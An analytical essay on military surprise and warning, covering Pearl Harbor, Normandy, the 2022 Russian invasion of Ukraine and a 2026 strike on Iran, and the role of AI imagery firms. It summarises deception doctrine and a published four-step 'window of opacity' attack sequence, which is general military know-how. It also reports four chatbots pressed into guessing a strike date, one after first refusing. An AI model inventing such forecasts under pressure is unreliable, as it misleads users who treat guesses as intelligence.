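Forecasting models seldom predict the start of a new war, so warning depends on what an attacker cannot hide and on how people interpret it. Both sides in the debate over military surprise agree that sensors have improved enormously. They disagree about how much an attacker can still hide, and about whether hiding matters much when victims so often misread what they can see.

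The idea that surprise is ending dates back to at least 2000, when Beth Kaspar, a US Air Force officer, wrote a thesis called "The End of Secrecy". As a remedy, she proposed building deception into every level of the American armed forces. Josef Koller of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space systems, cites her thesis in a 2019 paper.

### The case that surprise is ending

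Invading armies are large. In *At the Other Side of the Hill*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, Garnier and Néron-Bancel (2024) put a modern French division at almost 10,000 vehicles, which would form a column 500 kilometres long if spaced 50 metres apart on one road. Heavy armour usually covers long distances by rail, on lines that a satellite operator can list in advance. An invading army also needs fuel and ammunition depots and field hospitals. The hospitals may be the clearest sign of a planned attack, since no exercise requires beds for thousands of wounded. Sarah Adams, a former CIA targeting officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, points out that armies need the same supplies as ever but find it much harder to move them without leaving a signature, the heat, noise, radio emissions and other traces that sensors use to detect and identify a force.

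Soldiers leave signatures too. In *The Future of Deception in War*, Ryan and Singer (2025) recall how data from the fitness app Strava revealed the layout of several American facilities overseas. The signatures they describe include patterns of behaviour, such as a unit's exercise schedule or the dense radio traffic around a senior commander. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, and Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, doubt that surprise is ending, but they think that anyone who can collect signatures and interpret them quickly will have a decisive advantage.

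Until recently there were too few people to look at all this material. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite images, said that it would face a million times more data in about five years and would need eight million analysts in 20 years. Koller argues that automation can solve this problem. He describes a "GEOINT singularity", a future in which members of the public can get analysed images of anywhere on Earth in real time. (GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, which comes mainly from images and maps.) Three trends lead towards it: more satellites, better software for interpreting their images, and faster networks to deliver the results to a phone. The Missouri experiment with missile sites shows the kind of labour saving his argument relies on.

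Commanders could once schedule sensitive movements for the gaps between satellite passes, but Koller expects few or no such gaps to remain. Governments also have less power than they once had to stop satellite surveillance. A US commander who wants to keep American satellites from photographing an operation can ask for "shutter control", a temporary ban on taking or selling images of an area. The request goes to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then to the Secretary of Defense, then to the Secretary of Commerce, who notifies the company. This process is slow, and the order binds only American operators. It would not bind SatRevolution, for example, a Polish company that Koller says was planning 82 satellites. An American firm can also escape the rules if it owns no satellites. Ursa Space Systems, for instance, buys radar data from others and sells the analysis. Koller concludes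 that restrictions on American companies give the armed forces a false sense of security.

Having many watchers also makes it harder to fool them all. Suppose five groups study the same build-up, and each has an even chance of believing the attacker's cover story. If they judge independently, all five will believe it only about 3% of the time. The real figure must be higher, because the groups tend to use the same suppliers' pictures and read each other's posts, but the story still has to survive checks by people who gain prestige from exposing it. In CSIS's *The Challenge of Military Surprise in an Open World*, Matthew Slusher, a former military fellow there, says secrets also escape through whistleblowers, hackers and the sheer volume of online chatter, and speaks of the "death of secrecy" in military affairs.

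Writers in this camp often point to the front lines in Ukraine. Adams quotes the American general David Petraeus, who describes a "death zone" reaching about 35 kilometres on either side of parts of the front, where the time between spotting a target and firing at it has shrunk to minutes or seconds. This is good evidence about moving under observation during a war, but much weaker evidence about how wars begin, since a country at peace does not normally have swarms of drones over its neighbour's assembly areas.

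Koller himself doubts that the world will ever fully reach his singularity. Customers may not want to pay for constant images of everywhere, and collecting, analysing and sending data will always take some time. So far his caution looks justified. Planet had about 150 satellites when he wrote and has added more since, but a daily picture of most places is still far from constant watching.

### The case that surprise survives

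Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, published the classic study of Pearl Harbor in 1962. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), she found that the Americans had plenty of relevant materials and missed the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones". She called the relevant materials signals and the rest noise. Noise can be accurate. Much of it in 1941 pointed to a Japanese advance southward, and Japan did land troops in Malaya within hours of bombing Pearl Harbor.

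Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* is more sympathetic to the analysts than most hindsight is. The relevant information was spread across several government agencies, where bureaucracy delayed some of it and secrecy rules kept some from people who could have used it. Signals that look unmistakable today were ambiguous at the time, and some seemed inconsistent with an attack on Hawaii. Better sensors do not necessarily solve this problem, because a sensor that doubles the number of true reports may also double the number of irrelevant ones. Garnier and Néron-Bancel add that plentiful data can slow people down, because analysts keep asking for more information before they report and commanders wait for a last item to settle their doubts.

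Later historians moved the emphasis from analysts to leaders. According to a survey of this research by INSS (2025), they studied the German invasion of the Soviet Union, China's attack in Korea and the Yom Kippur War, and found that the problem was often not a lack of warning. The political scientist Richard Betts made the fullest version of this argument. He argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings they get, and he finds missed chances to react before Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars. War on the Rocks recounts an example from the autumn of 1950 that fits his thesis. American forces picked up many signs that China was about to enter the Korean War, and more as Chinese troops arrived. General Douglas MacArthur and his staff considered intervention possible but irrational, and refused to act on the signs. A live satellite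 feed would have shown them more Chinese soldiers without changing their opinion of what a rational Chinese government would do.

Disbelieving a warning is sometimes reasonable, because mobilising is expensive, it may provoke the enemy, and most alarms are false. Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book, reprinted by SKMurphy, lists among the causes of failure the alarm that has gone off so often that someone has disconnected it. It also lists people's inability to rise to an occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, which is usually too late. Copple similarly criticises military planners for dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones and planning as though the unambiguous kind will arrive in time. An attacker can exploit this hesitation by causing false alarms on purpose. Egypt's yearly exercises beside the Suez Canal caused false alarms, though Egypt may not have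 intended this at first.

More sensors may even help a deceiver. Ryan and Singer cite US military doctrine, which holds that the target of a deception is the enemy's decision-maker and that the enemy's sensors are normally a way to get the false story to him. An enemy with many sensors therefore offers many ways to reach him. Ryan and Singer say some deception increases ambiguity, so that the enemy cannot choose between several possibilities. Other deception reduces ambiguity by making the wrong possibility look convincing, which leaves the victim confident as well as mistaken. Posey and Metcalf's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) quotes Ryan and Singer's summary of their position, that "visibility is not the same as understanding".

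Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute, use the Normandy landings of June 1944 as their main modern example. The Allies could not hide nearly two million troops and several thousand ships in southern England, and the Germans knew that an invasion was coming. They expected it near Calais, the shortest crossing. To strengthen that belief, the Allies simulated the radio traffic of an army in south-eastern England, set up fake headquarters and equipment there, passed invented details through double agents, and put the famous general George Patton in command of the imaginary force. When the landings began in Normandy, German commanders kept their reserves near Calais to meet a second invasion that never came. The Allies achieved only tactical surprise, but it was enough to protect the landings.

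The 1991 Gulf War is relevant to the claim that an army cannot hide its fuel. Posey and Metcalf describe how the American-led coalition rehearsed amphibious landings and sent false radio messages to suggest an assault on the Kuwaiti coast, while its main force moved far inland to the west. Iraqi observers noticed new tent camps, bridging equipment and convoys of fuel tankers in the west, but their leaders attributed these to routine rotations or exercises because they expected the attack from the south. Iraq is an extreme case, though, because it had no reconnaissance satellites and the coalition controlled the sky. The same deception would have been harder against a country that could count the tankers every day.

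Askew and Salinas think future deceivers will also have to fool software. They suggest feeding it accurate but misleading data, flooding it with false signals, or showing it things not in its training data. Shaya's radar tests make the last suggestion credible, since unfamiliar scenery alone confused the network even though nobody was trying to trick it.

History also seems to favour the attacker. Most major wars between 1939 and 1980 began with surprise attacks, and Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, says that every attempt at surprise in the 20th century succeeded. That record probably overstates an attacker's odds of achieving surprise, because attackers who realised that the enemy was alert may have postponed the attack or called it off, and such cases are hard to count. Nearly all of Gat's cases also come from before private companies sold high-resolution satellite images.

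### How each side answers the other

Wohlstetter's explanation depends partly on the conditions of 1941, when the evidence was in separate files and secrecy kept it there. Public satellite images and flight data have no such barriers, and software can compare them all at once. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, argue that the American commanders could have done better even with the evidence they had. They applied Bayesian reasoning to the evidence from before Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was quite informative, though analysts misinterpreted it at the time. The probability of any particular attack remained fairly low, but the consequences were so serious that decision-makers would still have benefited from knowing that probability.

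A simple example shows why a low probability can justify action. Suppose that a full alert costs one unit, and that an attack on an unready fleet would cost 100 units more than an attack on a ready one. An alert is then worthwhile whenever:

Probability of attack × 100 > 1

The threshold is 1%. If the probability is 2%, the fleet should go on alert, although no attack will follow on 49 of every 50 such occasions. The obvious objection is Schelling's point that an alarm that goes off too often gets disconnected. After 49 false alarms, the crews may be exhausted and nobody may listen to the fiftieth warning. The calculation is right for a single decision but leaves out how each false alarm affects the next decision.

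Betts's argument that leaders disbelieve warnings is harder to answer with technology. Public evidence might help, because a government that dismisses a threat must now explain itself to journalists who have seen the same pictures. But publicity also helps the attacker spread its cover story, and a leader who wants to believe that the neighbouring army is on exercise will probably find a commentator who agrees.

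Believers in transparency reply that deception has become harder. A dummy tank that fooled a camera in 1944 would now also have to fool heat sensors and radar, with matching radio traffic and supply trucks around it. Ryan and Singer concede that analysts can see through a deception by combining many layers of information. But decoys have also improved. Garnier and Néron-Bancel describe an inflatable copy of the French CAESAR gun, made by the Czech firm Inflatech, that reproduces the gun's heat signature and imitates its appearance on radar. Another system covers a tank in plates that change temperature, so that it looks like an ordinary car to a thermal camera.

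The sceptics also think that faith in sensors causes surprises. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), an article about the Hamas attack of October 2023, identifies as an important cause overconfidence that technology will give warning and that it will help hold the line if warning fails. On this view, a well-equipped country is especially vulnerable when it has planned on its equipment working.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating surprise as all or nothing. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani proposes placing warnings on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. A country that learns of an attack a day ahead may have time to move its leaders and aircraft but not to call up its reserves, and the two sides can fairly disagree about whether it was surprised.

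In practice, the two sides recommend much the same thing. Koller urges the armed forces to get better at deception, and Adams expects constant observation to speed up the contest between finding and hiding. Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026) argues that, because hiding is no longer enough, the US Army should train small units to deceive. Slusher writes of the death of secrecy, but he thinks surprise is harder to achieve and far from obsolete. Most of these writers would go no further than saying that large attacks are becoming harder and more expensive to conceal, which still leaves room for a good deal of surprise.

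### Surprise in short windows

Garnier and Néron-Bancel take a position between the two camps. They regard transparency as something an army has to win and can lose, like control of the air, not a permanent feature of the battlefield. Transparency has come and gone before. Until the late 18th century, armies marched in a single mass that light cavalry could easily find. When the French divided theirs into corps that marched separately, an enemy who found one corps still did not know where the others were or what they would do next.

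At present, they argue, physical things are getting easier to see, while intentions remain obscure. An attacker should therefore accept that the enemy will see its forces most of the time, and try to create a "window of opacity" at the moment that counts. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Wait for bad weather, preferably on a very dark night.
2. Blind or jam the enemy's sensors in the chosen area.
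3. Disrupt the command posts that combine the sensors' reports, using electronic and cyber attacks as well as other strikes.
4. Launch the main attack from a place that is hard to see into.

The attacker might also turn off its transmitters, which would make it harder to detect and puzzle an enemy who had studied how it normally fights. If no window is available, Garnier and Néron-Bancel recommend a "rushed attack", in which scattered units concentrate quickly and strike after very little preparation. The enemy sees everything but has too little time to respond.

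They also list ways in which an army with excellent sensors can still fail. It may see everything and misunderstand it, see almost everything but miss the crucial part, or believe convincing fakes. It may also see and understand the attack but lack the forces to stop it, having spent too much on sensors. Writers on both sides mostly neglect this last possibility, which matters especially for small countries. A government with a limited budget might gain more from extra air-defence missiles than from another satellite contract.

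The paper does not estimate how long a window would last, and it says that coordinating all the steps would be complicated. Its advice is mainly for a war that has already started. In peacetime, jamming a neighbour's radars would itself be an alarm, so a window could hide only the last few hours of preparation. That may still be enough against a country that needs two days to mobilise, as Israel did in 1973, because it could do little if the jamming were its first warning.

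### Four points on which they part

Whether observers can tell when a visible force will move depends largely on its final preparations. Believers in transparency expect the last steps before an attack, such as loading ammunition and moving headquarters, to stand out. Sceptics reply that a force can complete most of these steps and then wait for weeks, while the order to attack takes seconds to send. If the last visible step is as short as the missile loading in the earlier example, a satellite that passes twice a day will probably miss it. Continuous coverage would make detection more likely, but a defender who has watched a force stay ready for a month may have stopped paying attention.

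A useful attack can perhaps be small or disguised. Koller's own suggestions for avoiding detection include using smaller forces and making military activity look innocuous, and Slusher thinks raids, ambushes and cyberattacks can still catch an enemy off guard. Nobody can occupy a large country this way, so how much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Killing a leader or wrecking aircraft on the ground takes far fewer people than an invasion. An air force may not need to gather before it attacks. Israeli aircraft flew from their home bases in June 1967, so a satellite would have found no unusual concentration of them the evening before.

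Even when images of forces don't reveal the date of an attack, other signals might. Soldiers may say goodbye to their families online, radios may fall silent, and people who know the plan may bet on it. An attacker can respond by telling fewer people, and US doctrine on deception already calls for strict limits on who knows. It can also fake normal activity, as Japan did with its radio traffic in 1941, but it has to fake more as the enemy watches more sources. The disagreement is over whether attackers can keep up, which may depend on how many people have to know the date.

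The last disagreement is over whether access to the data would survive a war. Koller emphasises that no single government can switch off all the world's commercial satellites. Ryan and Singer are less confident about the system as a whole. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, a Russian cyberattack disabled the satellite internet modems of tens of thousands of people in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The United States, Russia, China and India have all tested missiles that can destroy satellites, and several countries are developing weapons that attack from orbit. An enemy could also insert false data into the networks, which may be worse than cutting them off because the victim might not notice. Satellite companies can also choose to withhold images, as Planet did over Iran. An attacker who can interrupt the supply still has to time it carefully, because a blackout over one border weeks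 before an attack would itself be a warning.

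## Attacks after visible build-ups in Ukraine and Iran

The Russian build-up before the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and the American build-up before the attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 were both publicly visible. Russia's final preparations gave some indication of when it would attack, because its army had to leave its camps and drive to the border before crossing it. The aircraft around Iran were already within reach of their targets, and in public images they looked much the same on the day before the attack as they had earlier that week.

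### Four months of pictures from Russia

Russia massed troops near Ukraine twice in 2021. In April it announced a "surprise check" of its forces in the south and west, and Ukrainian sources estimated the number of troops at up to 80,000. According to Axios' *The TikTok war* (2022), the first TikTok videos of equipment heading for the border appeared that spring. No invasion followed, so the autumn build-up had a harmless precedent. Egypt's exercises beside the Suez Canal before 1973 had set a similar one.

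Tanks and guns from Siberia had stayed since spring at Pogonovo, a training ground near Voronezh. By 27 October, according to the defence information company Janes (2021), satellite images showed its vehicle stores empty. The equipment had moved to Yelnya, a town near the Belarusian border, and on 1 November journalists including Christiaan Triebert of the New York Times published a satellite image of it there. The Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian investigators, notes that the military analysts Michael Kofman and Konrad Muzyka linked the vehicles to the 41st Combined Arms Army. That army is based in Novosibirsk, more than 2,000 miles away, according to CSIS's *Moscow’s Continuing Ukrainian Buildup*. CSIS also found 17% more structures for storing equipment and housing troops outside Yelnya.

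DFRLab's *How Russia is placing troops and equipment near the Ukraine border* (2021) puts the camp at Yelnya about 170 kilometres from Ukraine and the Conflict Intelligence Team about 300, so an observer could take the move there for a threat to Kyiv from the north or for a step back from the border. Later reports made the second reading harder to defend. On 11 November Janes reported at least 60 tanks from the Moscow area at a railway station south of Voronezh, less than 250 kilometres from Ukraine. A satellite image that appeared on 6 December showed more of the Siberian army's equipment at Yelnya than the one from 1 November. By mid-February Axios put the total at about 130,000 troops.

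People did most of this work by hand. Analysts at the Centre for Information Resilience, a nonprofit that investigates influence operations, checked videos of troop movements by comparing landmarks in the footage with satellite images. beSpacific's *If Russia Invades Ukraine, TikTok Will See It Up Close* gives their totals as 79 pieces of footage in January and 166 in the part of February before the article appeared. A vehicle detector could have counted the tanks at Yelnya faster than a person, but it would not have shown that they belonged in Siberia. Analysts knew that from following the Russian army for years.

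The same kind of checking exposed a false story. In mid-February Russia said it was sending troops home, and the state broadcaster Russia Today showed footage of some of them leaving. The Centre for Information Resilience (2022) traced the footage to Bakhchisaray railway station in Crimea, 180 kilometres from mainland Ukraine, and concluded that the troops had not been close to the border. NATO's secretary general also used commercial satellite images to show that the claimed withdrawal was false, according to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. This is good evidence that a cover story is hard to maintain when many people are checking it independently, at least when it concerns something as easy to photograph as a train full of tanks.

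### The last four days

On 20 February, satellite images from the American company Maxar showed that most of the combat units at Soloti, a Russian camp near the border, had left in convoys. Other equipment stood in a field about 15 kilometres north of Ukraine, according to RFE/RL's *Latest Satellite Photos Show New Russian Military Activity Near Ukraine* (2022). RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Bolstering Of Russian Forces And Supplies Around Ukraine* described images taken the next day of a new field hospital on the edge of Belgorod and troops less than 20 kilometres from the border. Believers in transparency expect final preparations like these, with units out of their camps and medical care in place, to stand out. But the images were compatible with an attack that night, an attack a week later, or a last attempt to frighten Kyiv into concessions.

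White (2022), in *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war*, describes how graduate students in California found the sign that narrowed the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine to hours. On 22 February one student, Steven De La Fuente, noticed a Russian unit in a radar image from Capella Space. Its vehicles stood in formation just off a highway, ready to move, with no sign that they were making camp. White then found a TikTok video of the same unit on the road. The following afternoon another student, John Ford, wondered whether military movements would disturb civilian traffic and checked Google Maps. A little after 5 p.m., about 3 a.m. in Ukraine, he found a traffic jam exactly where the armoured unit had been.

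Their professor, Jeffrey Lewis, tweeted that someone was on the move. About an hour later, Vladimir Putin declared his "special military operation". Lewis told VICE that he thought his team had seen the invasion first, "in a traffic app" (*Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*).

Machine learning played a small part in this. Google's software estimates traffic automatically from the phones of people on the road, who may have been civilian drivers stuck behind a column rather than soldiers. But no program was monitoring for an invasion. The idea came from a student, who could interpret the jam only because two other people had already found the unit.

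Bayes' rule shows how much their earlier work mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that the students put the chance of an invasion that night at 20%, and that such a jam would appear beside the unit on 90% of invasion nights and 2% of other nights. Seeing the jam would then raise the chance to about 92%. If they had started from one in 1,000, as they might for a quiet border, the same jam would raise it to only about 4%. A system that searched the world's roads for 3 a.m. jams would therefore mostly find jams caused by accidents and roadworks.

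An hour's public notice is far too short to call up reserves. The jam also revealed only one of the places where Russia would attack, on the road towards Kharkiv. It did not reveal the airborne assault on Hostomel airfield, just outside Kyiv.

### What governments added from secret sources

Open sources showed that Russia could invade Ukraine, but the evidence that it intended to, and how, came mostly from spying. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that US officials had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained "extraordinary detail" on its plans. By October 2021, before the first images of Yelnya appeared, American intelligence indicated a large attack, and officials judged that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. Britain relied heavily on GCHQ, which intercepts communications, and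 on the Secret Intelligence Service for evidence of Russian intentions. Lieutenant General Sir Jim Hockenhull, then head of British defence intelligence, described open sources as a screen onto which his analysts could project their assessments.

Satellite images and secret reports together showed that the build-up was meant to last. British officials became worried in the autumn when important units stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition after Zapad-21, a large exercise held that September. Satellite images then revealed the supporting units that an invasion would need, as War on the Rocks recounts.

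The governments had more trouble predicting the date. Gustafson and colleagues list forecasts of an invasion on 20 January, which was five weeks early; on 16 February, eight days early; and before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, at least four days early. Some of these may have been real plans that Russia changed, perhaps because Washington had published them. Putin may also not have chosen a date when the forecasts were made. CIA director Bill Burns visited Moscow late in 2021, and the White House said afterwards that Putin had not yet decided. American analysts expected him to wait until the last minute, and Gustafson and colleagues think they were right.

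Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst who wrote a standard work on warning, had described the difficulty long before. She wrote that once troops are in position, commanders usually need to give the order to attack only a few hours ahead. Secret sources can reveal a decision to attack sooner than satellites can, but only after someone has made it. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and on 23 February his secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the invasion would begin the next day. The signs American officials relied on included a delivery of blood supplies to the border.

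Estonia's foreign intelligence service took the more sensible approach of forecasting Russia's readiness instead of an invasion date. It said in its annual report that Russia would be able to launch a full-scale operation from the second half of February, and would then need only a political decision. The forecast was correct, but it was weak as a warning because it would also have been correct if Putin had called off the invasion. A government that acted on it would have had to stay on alert for as long as the troops remained.

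Very few people in Russia knew the date of the invasion, which surprised members of the Russian government and armed forces. Soldiers' TikTok videos showed where their units were, but the soldiers could not reveal the date because they did not know it.

### Why Kyiv, Paris and Berlin doubted

France had a clear picture of the build-up going back to the Zapad exercise, according to the general who took over its military intelligence service after the invasion. The service disagreed with the Americans about what the build-up meant. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said his analysts thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, as American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000 by August 2023. But they wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same estimate, and intelligence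 from allies persuaded them otherwise only the evening before the attack.

Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, reportedly told Burns shortly before the invasion that it would not happen. He then travelled to Kyiv for talks and was there when it began. He later admitted that the British and American services had got the timing right, but added that they had been wrong before. His comment shows how each predicted date that passed without an invasion made the next easier to dismiss.

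Many of the doubters did expect some kind of attack. Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice president of the German service, says in Ukrinform's *Former vice president of Germany’s BND* that everyone could see Russian troops massing, but that most European agencies expected a limited operation, not an advance on Kyiv. Kahl spoke in January of thousands of scenarios, including more support for the separatists in eastern Ukraine. Counting tanks could not show which kind of attack was coming, because a force large enough for a full invasion is also large enough for a limited one.

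The Ukrainian government made a similar mistake. Its planners expected the main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where fighting had continued since 2014. They could see the Russian troops north of Kyiv but took them for a diversion, because they thought the force was too small to capture the city and the terrain was unsuited to an offensive. As a result, the Russians outnumbered the defenders there by 12 to 1 in the opening stage and achieved tactical surprise at Hostomel. The error resembles the German one about Calais in 1944, although enemy deception played little part in it.

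President Volodymyr Zelensky also had reasons to play down warnings whether or not he believed them. In January he asked Biden to calm the messaging because talk of invasion was frightening the markets. Estimates put the cost to Ukraine's economy at more than $15 billion. He later said that panic would have driven people out of the country and let the Russians "devour" it. His commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster but ran into political barriers. If Zelensky's fear was reasonable, publicity made his decision harder, since alarming satellite images reached citizens and investors as well as his generals.

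Gustafson and colleagues conclude that Russia achieved some tactical surprise but no strategic surprise. By their definition, strategic surprise must also help the attacker destroy a sizeable part of the enemy's forces. Russia clearly did not meet that condition, because it failed to destroy Ukraine's air force or air defences. Without that condition, the answer depends on which Ukrainians are considered. An adviser close to Zelensky said he thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing, while parts of the armed forces were already preparing.

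The governments with the best secret intelligence misjudged how the fighting would go. American officials thought Kyiv could fall quickly, and Ukraine's national security chief, Oleksiy Danilov, recalls hearing that the country would be conquered in four or five days. General Scott Berrier, who ran the US Defense Intelligence Agency, called his own doubts about the Ukrainians' will to fight "a bad assessment". Images of equipment do not show morale, training or whether an army has packed enough fuel, and the Russians had prepared for an operation of only about four days.

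### MizarVision and the forces around Iran

Public monitoring relied more on software in 2026, much of it from Chinese companies. MizarVision, founded in 2021 and with fewer than 200 employees, owns no satellites. It combines satellite images from undisclosed sources with ADS-B and AIS signals, and uses AI models to label military equipment. Its first large batch of images of the American build-up appeared on 20 February, eight days before the attack, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*. The labels, in Chinese, identified aircraft types and missile-defence systems.

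Over the following week MizarVision covered bases from Israel to the Indian Ocean. The aviation news site FlightGlobal describes the company's images of Prince Sultan air base in Saudi Arabia, which showed seven E-3 airborne radar aircraft and two E-11 communications aircraft. An image of Al Udeid in Qatar from 26 February showed a refuelling tanker, two transport aircraft and about seven attack helicopters. On 27 February, about 24 hours before the attack began, MizarVision reported that transport aircraft were continually bringing supplies to Ovda, an air base in southern Israel, where seven F-22 stealth fighters were parked and four more were on the runway.

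The published counts agree fairly well with other evidence. The count of seven E-3s is close to the six airborne radar aircraft that analyst William Goodhind had identified in the Reuters image of 21 February. The count of 11 F-22s at Ovda matches an image that MizarVision had posted the day before on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and is close to the dozen that TWZ had reported leaving Virginia. These were easy conditions for a detector, with large aircraft on open concrete under a clear sky. The company also chose which images to publish, so readers cannot tell from the posts how often its software misses or misidentifies objects.

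The E-3s were probably the most informative objects, because there are so few of them. bne IntelliNews' *China's high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* notes that about a fifth of the American E-3 fleet was visible at Prince Sultan more than a week before the war. It treats this as proof that the attack was imminent, but a government that wanted to look serious in a negotiation would send the same aircraft. Still, gathering a scarce type in one region means leaving other places without it, and a government is somewhat less likely to do that for a bluff.

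Carriers are harder to follow because they move. A ship doing 30 knots can be about 670 kilometres from its last position after 12 hours. A carrier is easy to recognise once a satellite is pointed at the right patch of sea, because it is more than 330 metres long and covers over 110 pixels even at three-metre resolution. MizarVision found the USS Gerald R. Ford as it left Souda Bay in Crete, where its starting point was known, and published images of aircraft on its deck on 26 February. For the USS Abraham Lincoln, it also used public flight data as a cue, as satellite operators do when tipping and cueing. Its analysts followed the broadcast position of a P-8A patrol aircraft from Bahrain to a part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier was believed to be, and concluded that the aircraft was probably protecting it.

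FlightGlobal argues that AI can now search thousands of pictures for a carrier or a radar aircraft, work that once needed many skilled analysts. The software did widen coverage. MizarVision, a company with fewer than 200 employees, published labelled images of bases in several countries and both carrier groups within days. But Reuters, CSIS, aircraft spotters and specialist news sites had already shown the public the same build-up without software of this kind. MizarVision added detail and made the information easier to use, including for anyone choosing targets. In May 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on the company for supporting Iran's military activities, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Enabling Iran* (2026).

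### Jing'an's larger claims

Jing'an Technology, another company from Hangzhou in eastern China, made bolder claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* quotes a post in which the company said it had locked onto more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft, and recorded over 100,000 military movements, between the end of January and the beginning of February. The US Navy has fewer than 300 ships, and CSIS counted fewer than 20 in the Middle East in late February, so most of the ships Jing'an claimed to track must have been elsewhere, unless it counted something other than warships. Tracking a third of the navy around the world would be impressive, but it is hard to see what that would reveal about an attack on Iran.

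The company also says that its AI system, Jingqi, detected early signs of the conflict before 28 February. 19FortyFive, a defence website, repeats the claim but says it may be propaganda. Even if the claim is true, news outlets were already reporting a rise in American deployments. A useful test would be how often the system reported such signs before deployments that ended peacefully, but Jing'an has not provided that information.

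Jing'an later withdrew its most spectacular claim. On 2 March it said that it had intercepted voice communications from B-2 stealth bombers and reconstructed their flight path home. It added that no stealth is absolute against AI. Reporters at Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, found that aviation enthusiasts had posted the same recording on X a day earlier. B-2 crews talk to controllers by ordinary radio when taking off and landing, so an amateur with a receiver can hear them. Joseph Wen, a researcher on the Chinese military, thought that Jing'an had probably guessed the route from the B-2 raid on Iran in 2025. The company eventually published a version of the post without the bombers.

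A recording of bombers flying home would have been useless as a warning in any case, because the bombs had already fallen. Graham Webster of Stanford University suggested that such claims may reflect these companies' desire to seem relevant more than their abilities. Jing'an lists the Chinese army as a client and has raised about $29 million, so it had reason to impress customers and investors.

### Forecasting the date

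Shortly before the attack, MizarVision provided a picture and its own assessment that American fighters in the region were "all in position", that there were no signs of large-scale activity, and that Israel would probably carry out any pre-emptive strike by itself. Ynet's *How Israel pulled off a second surprise against Iran* notes that the company was wrong, because the United States and Israel attacked together.

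The first part of the report was right, and the rest was a reasonable but wrong inference from it. Aircraft already at their operating bases have few visible steps left to take before an attack. According to Al Majalla's *Israel’s long penetration war pays off*, President Trump gave the order about ten hours before the first missiles hit, which would be close to midnight on Friday in Tehran. The missiles hit the compound at about 9:40 a.m. Tehran time, or 8:10 in Israel, about two hours after sunrise there. Optical satellites therefore had little daylight between the order and the attack in which to photograph the Israeli bases. Radar satellites could have looked at night, but they would mostly have found aircraft parked where they had been all week. Four F-22s on a runway the day before might have been a sign, but fighters also use runways for training. No image could have shown whether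 Washington would decide to join in.

Software did appear to have predicted the date in another case. On 25 February The Jerusalem Post published an experiment in which it pressed four chatbots to name the day of a hypothetical American strike. When the war began on 28 February, the date that xAI's Grok had given, posts on X celebrated the prediction. A later article in The Jerusalem Post set out all the answers:

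| Chatbot | Date given | Days after the actual attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 28 February | 0 |
| ChatGPT, first answer | 1 March | 1 |
| ChatGPT, later answer | 3 March | 3 |
| Gemini | 4 to 6 March | 4 to 6 |
| Claude | 7 or 8 March | 7 or 8 |

The four chatbots together had named eight of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March. An attack on almost any of those days would have matched a prediction, and users would have shared that one and forgotten the others. Claude at first refused to name a date because any answer would be invented, which was the best response of the four, but it then gave in and named one, as the others did.

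Grok's reasoning was also doubtful. It tied its date to the outcome of talks in Geneva, but an Israeli defence official told Reuters that planners had fixed the launch date weeks earlier. A chatbot had only the news to go on, unlike some people who may have bet on the strike date. Iran could not have known in advance which chatbot to believe, and the other three suggested that it had more time. Gemini also predicted that the first strike would probably come at night, as the Iranians expected.

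### What stayed hidden on 28 February

Every earlier Israeli attack on Iran had come in darkness, and Israeli intelligence judged that Iran was expecting another overnight attack. Al Majalla calls that expectation rational, because an advanced air force can fight at night with sensors its opponent lacks, and fewer civilians are on the roads. Israel and the United States instead attacked on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week, when senior officials were gathering at Khamenei's compound in Pasteur Street. Egypt had likewise timed its patrols in 1967 for the hour when a competent enemy would be expected to attack.

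No commercial satellite could have revealed the meeting. Al Majalla, drawing largely on a Financial Times investigation, reports that the Israelis had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years before. One camera showed where Khamenei's bodyguards parked. Israeli intelligence used such footage to work out which guard usually accompanied which official, and used AI to analyse very large amounts of data on Khamenei's habits. A human source for the CIA confirmed that Khamenei would be there that morning and who would be with him. During the attack, phones near the compound returned a busy signal, so nobody could call to warn the guards.

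Machine learning therefore probably helped the attackers achieve surprise more than it helped the public see the attack coming. The attackers' software used stolen camera footage and phone records, which outsiders could not buy. The US military also used AI tools to handle data and hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). MizarVision's models worked from pictures of parked aircraft, which don't show when a meeting in Tehran will take place.

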